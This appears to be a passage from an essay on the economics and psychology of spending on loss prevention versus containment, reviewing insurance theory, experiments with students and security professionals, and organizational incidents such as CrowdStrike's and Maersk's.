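A smaller s reduces the return on prevention and containment by the same proportion. Muermann and Kunreuther (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, model prevention by two neighbors whose losses can spread to each other, like fires between apartments. Each owner who makes a fire less likely also protects the other but counts only half of the joint benefit, so both spend too little. Losses that fall on outsiders therefore explain why an organization underspends in general, but not yet why it would underspend more on containment.

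The balance between prevention and containment changes when outsiders pay for the top part of a loss. Suppose the firm in the worked example pays the first $25m and the government pays anything above that. Halving the 10% chance of failure still saves the firm an average of $1.25m a year, more than the $1m it costs. Halving the $50m loss saves the firm nothing, because it would pay $25m either way. So the firm buys prevention and refuses containment, although containment would save the government an average of $2.5m a year if the firm bought nothing else.

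Several organizations were in roughly this position, including CrowdStrike, whose contracts limited its liability, and the owners of American nuclear plants, whose insurance arrangements covered only about $12bn. Plant owners have another reason to favor prevention, because preventing a meltdown saves the reactor, while a filter helps only after the reactor is ruined. The explanation fails for PocketOS, which stood to lose its own business records, and for Maersk, which itself bore a loss of at least $250m.

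Muermann and Kunreuther suggest that insurers require customers to pay the first part of a loss, called the deductible. A deductible strengthens the incentive for prevention, but it gives the customer no reason to reduce a loss that already exceeds it, unless the insurer charges the customer less in return.

An expected rescue works like free insurance. *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance* (Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette, 2016) tested whether people treat insurance and containment, which the paper calls self-insurance, as alternatives. Participants faced a possible loss and chose how much of each to buy under six different insurance tariffs. When the unit price of insurance rose, they bought less insurance and more containment, as Ehrlich and Becker had predicted. But they adjusted by less than the theory implied and kept their total protection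 fairly stable. A free rescue would therefore probably discourage containment, though by less than the theory implies.

Homeowners near American forests are the best example of people counting on a rescue, because the federal government pays most of the cost of defending their houses. Creditors who lent to British banks at low interest rates before 2008 were also counting on a rescue. There is little evidence that anyone did so in the other cases.

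### What a cautious buyer should choose

More cautious people do not always spend more on prevention, even though it can avoid a failure altogether. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt 1984; journal version 1985) proved that more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but not always more self-protection, which makes it less likely.

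In a model with two outcomes, a loss of known size either happens or doesn't. Suppose a shop owner has $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $80,000 of it. She can spend $4,000 to halve either the chance of the loss or its size.

| Choice | Chance of loss | Left if no loss | Left after a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $92,000 |
| Prevention | 5% | $96,000 | $16,000 | $92,000 |
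| Containment | 10% | $96,000 | $56,000 | $92,000 |

All three choices leave her with the same amount on average. But if the loss happens despite her prevention, she is $4,000 worse off than if she had bought nothing. Containment raises her worst outcome from $20,000 to $56,000. An owner who cared only about the worst outcome would buy containment and refuse prevention.

The general argument has the same shape. Let w be the owner's wealth and u(w) the value she puts on having it, where u rises more slowly as she gets richer. If she spends x on prevention, her expected utility is:

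p(x)u(w - x - L) + (1 - p(x))u(w - x)

Each dollar of prevention makes the worst outcome, w - x - L, a dollar worse. If she spends y on containment instead, her expected utility is:

pu(w - y - L(y)) + (1 - p)u(w - y)

If an owner with wealth w spends y on containment and still suffers a loss of L(y), her worst outcome is w - y - L(y). This outcome improves as long as the last dollar spent reduces the loss by more than a dollar. A more risk-averse owner gives more weight to the worst outcome, so she always finds containment more attractive than a less risk-averse owner does. Prevention makes the worst outcome less likely but also worse, so she may find it either more or less attractive than a less risk-averse owner does.

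For rare losses, though, caution usually raises spending on prevention too. Courbage and colleagues explain that, for one simple kind of utility function, more risk-averse people buy more prevention whenever the chance of a loss is below one half. Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, reaches similar conclusions when people pay in one period and face the loss in the next. Greater risk aversion always raises spending on containment (self-insurance), and it raises spending on prevention (self-protection) if the loss is unlikely enough. Most of the failures in the table were unlikely in any given year, so theory gives no reason to expect cautious organizations to neglect prevention. It also predicts that caution should push them toward containment, the opposite of the pattern that critics describe.

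Uncertainty about the risk should have a similar effect. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* gives simple conditions under which people who dislike unknown probabilities buy more self-insurance and less self-protection. Companies rarely know their chance of a serious cyberattack, so if they dislike unknown probabilities, they should favor backups over firewalls.

Containment loses this advantage if it might not work. If the shop owner spends $4,000 on a backup that fails to restore, she ends up with $16,000, the same as if prevention had failed. Courbage and colleagues describe a 1991 result by Briys and others showing that when self-insurance might fail, a more risk-averse person may buy less of it. An organization that has never restored its backups may therefore have some reason to doubt their value, although testing them would usually be cheaper than giving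 up on them.

After fifty years of work, researchers have not settled how much people should spend on prevention. The economist Han Bleichrodt called this difficulty the "prevention puzzle", as Peter (2024) recalls in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of the field.

### What people chose in experiments

In some experiments, people are strongly attracted to removing a risk completely. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 students to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property at the normal premium. The insurer then offered a "probabilistic" policy for half the price. After a loss, there was a 50% chance that the owner would pay the other half and the insurer would cover everything, and a 50% chance that the insurer would refund the payment and cover nothing. Under standard theory, a risk-averse person who is undecided about the full policy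 should want the half-price one, but 80% of the students refused it.

*Attitudes toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) described two polluted sites, one causing eight cancers a year and the other four. Two of the cleanup plans would each prevent six cancers. A third would prevent only five but make the site causing four completely safe, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the plans that would prevent six.

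Prevention seldom removes a risk entirely, but these results could still explain a preference for it if people believe that it can, because containment starts from the assumption that a failure will happen. Kahneman and Tversky compared their half-price policy to a burglar alarm, which makes a burglary less likely without ruling it out. By that comparison, the students' refusal of the policy is evidence that people dislike measures that only reduce a risk, as most prevention does.

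Security professionals did not show the same preference for reducing a risk to zero. In *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) questioned 78 current and former students of a British university, most of whom worked in security. In one set of questions, participants stated the most they would pay to protect a $75,000 asset by halving the chance of losing it, halving the loss, or removing the risk. Halving the chance saved the same amount on average as halving the loss.

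| Chance of losing $75,000 | Average saving | Offered to halve the chance | Offered to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,875 | $7,765 | $10,534 |
| 15% | $5,625 | $10,753 | $12,783 |
| 50% | $18,750 | $17,241 | $19,063 |

At the two lower probabilities, participants offered significantly more to halve the loss. At 5%, 45 offered more for containment, 23 offered more for prevention and 10 offered the same for both. The difference at 50% could be due to chance. Participants offered about $12,100 to remove the 5% risk altogether, only 15% more than to halve the loss, although removing the risk was worth twice as much.

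Mersinas and colleagues expected the opposite preference. The preference they found appeared only in the security scenarios and not when the same people considered plain lotteries with a $50 loss, so something about the setting seems to have mattered. Participants' pay did not depend on the prices they gave. At 5%, they offered between four and six times the average saving, which a security budget would be unlikely to match.

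*Individual Preferences in Security Risk Decision Making*, an exploratory online survey of security professionals, also supports this conclusion. Most respondents concentrated on the impact of an attack and seemed to ignore its likelihood. People who think mainly about impact should be easy to interest in containment.

Experiments with ordinary participants have mostly found little difference in how people value prevention and containment. *The Impact of Self-Protection and Self-Insurance on Individual Response to Risk* (Shogren, 1990), an early exception, compared four experimental markets. Valuations were highest when individuals bought self-protection (prevention) for themselves and lowest when groups bought self-insurance (containment) together.

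Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, found a flaw in Shogren's design. Participants won money if the loss didn't happen. Suppose there is an even chance of winning $1 or losing $4. Anyone should pay more for complete prevention, which guarantees the $1, than for complete containment, which only cancels the $4 loss and leaves the participant with nothing half the time.

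Di Mauro and Maffioletti repeated the comparison without the prize, using 82 students. Each student received £10 and faced a 3%, 20%, 50% or 80% chance of losing it. In an auction, some bid to reduce the chance to zero (prevention) and others bid to reduce the loss to zero (containment). Either one removed the risk of losing the £10. At a 20% chance of loss, the average bids were £2.50 for prevention and £2.55 for containment. At 50%, they were £5.17 and £4.34.

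The experiment made 16 comparisons, including some in which the students did not know the exact probability. Prevention drew significantly higher bids in five of them, when chance alone would produce about one. Di Mauro and Maffioletti concluded that there was no good evidence of a general preference, and only two of the 12 students who took part in both auctions consistently bid more for prevention. The results are consistent with a slight preference for prevention, but not a large one. Özdemir (2017), in *Impact of Outcome Ambiguity on Self-Insurance and Self-Protection*, also found that people who knew the risks did not see prevention and damage containment differently.

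The best experimental support for the critics comes from *Investment decisions in acquiring information security measures*, a dissertation from Texas Tech University. Participants dividing a security budget put more into prevention than into detection and response, even though both gave the same return. This bias ranged from 30% to 60%. They also overspent in total by about 13% of the asset's value at every level of risk.

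If the returns were equal however participants split the money, the bias did not reduce their returns. It would reduce returns at a company that had already used its best options for prevention. The comparison also concerned detection and response, and some participants may have doubted that detecting an attack would help. Mersinas and colleagues avoided that doubt by stating how much smaller the loss would be. People may therefore need to know how much containment will save before they value it well, and otherwise fall back on prevention.

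### From individuals to organizations

The experiments test whether individuals prefer prevention, but they leave out most of the conditions that the organizational explanations depend on. A student given £10 by the experimenter decides alone, knows the odds and gets exactly the protection she pays for. In a company, one department may pay for a measure that benefits another, and nobody knows how well it will work. The experiments' mixed results make the organizational explanations more plausible but don't prove them.

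Expertise doesn't seem to remove ordinary errors. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) analyzed 208 sessions of a tabletop security game with 948 players, including board members, risk analysts and security experts. No group of experts made significantly better decisions than anyone else. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) compared professionals with inexperienced players over 1,479 runs of a simulation. The professionals had no better understanding of how long it takes to build up a company's defenses.

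Groups add problems that individuals don't have. CREST's *Cyber security decisions* describes a security game, Decisions and Disruptions, in which outspokenness and seniority clearly influenced what the players chose. If the most senior person in a real meeting thinks the firewall is good enough, an engineer who knows that nobody has tested the backups may stay quiet.

### What raised spending on containment

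Spending changed fastest after disasters. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its configuration files within 18 days, and Replit and Railway announced new limits within days. A disaster removes several obstacles at once, because nobody can still believe that prevention is enough and senior managers will order departments to cooperate. But organizations tend to fix only the weakness that hurt them. Cloudflare began releasing its firewall rules in stages after its 2019 outage, but changes to other kinds of configuration caused failures in 2025. Organizations learn much less from disasters elsewhere. Ireland's health service still had a flat network four years after NotPetya crippled Maersk.

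The effect of a disaster can also fade, as it did among New Orleans voters after Hurricane Katrina. Britain began to loosen its ring-fencing rules for banks six years after they came fully into force.

Mandates reach organizations that have not yet had a disaster and are the most direct remedy when outsiders bear the loss. Banks would not have built ring-fences voluntarily, and plant owners had little reason to strengthen their vents. But a regulator can require too much. By the NRC staff's central estimate, requiring filters at all 31 reactors would have cost about $460m more than the filters were worth.

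Managers have a reason to invest in containment before a disaster if it saves money every year, for example by making a payment-card assessment cheaper. Lower insurance premiums could have a similar effect. But managers will contain only as much as the saving covers, which for a retailer means the machines that handle cards. The saving also exists only because the card industry requires the assessment.

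Rehearsals are cheaper than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. A large American company bought new backup storage after its board learned during an exercise that the company could not recover. Repeated practice may also help, since the professionals in Jalali's study were better than novices at learning to act before an attack. At BP's refinery in Lima, a game persuaded managers to accept six months of higher maintenance costs, although the benefit there was more prevention.

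A rehearsal works only if someone then pays to fix what it reveals. Ireland's health managers accepted their auditors' recommendations on backups in 2019 but still had not fixed the backups by 2021. British financial regulators combine rehearsal with a mandate, so a bank that finds it would recover too slowly must act. The rule sets a recovery time but doesn't prescribe equipment, so the bank can choose the cheapest way to comply.
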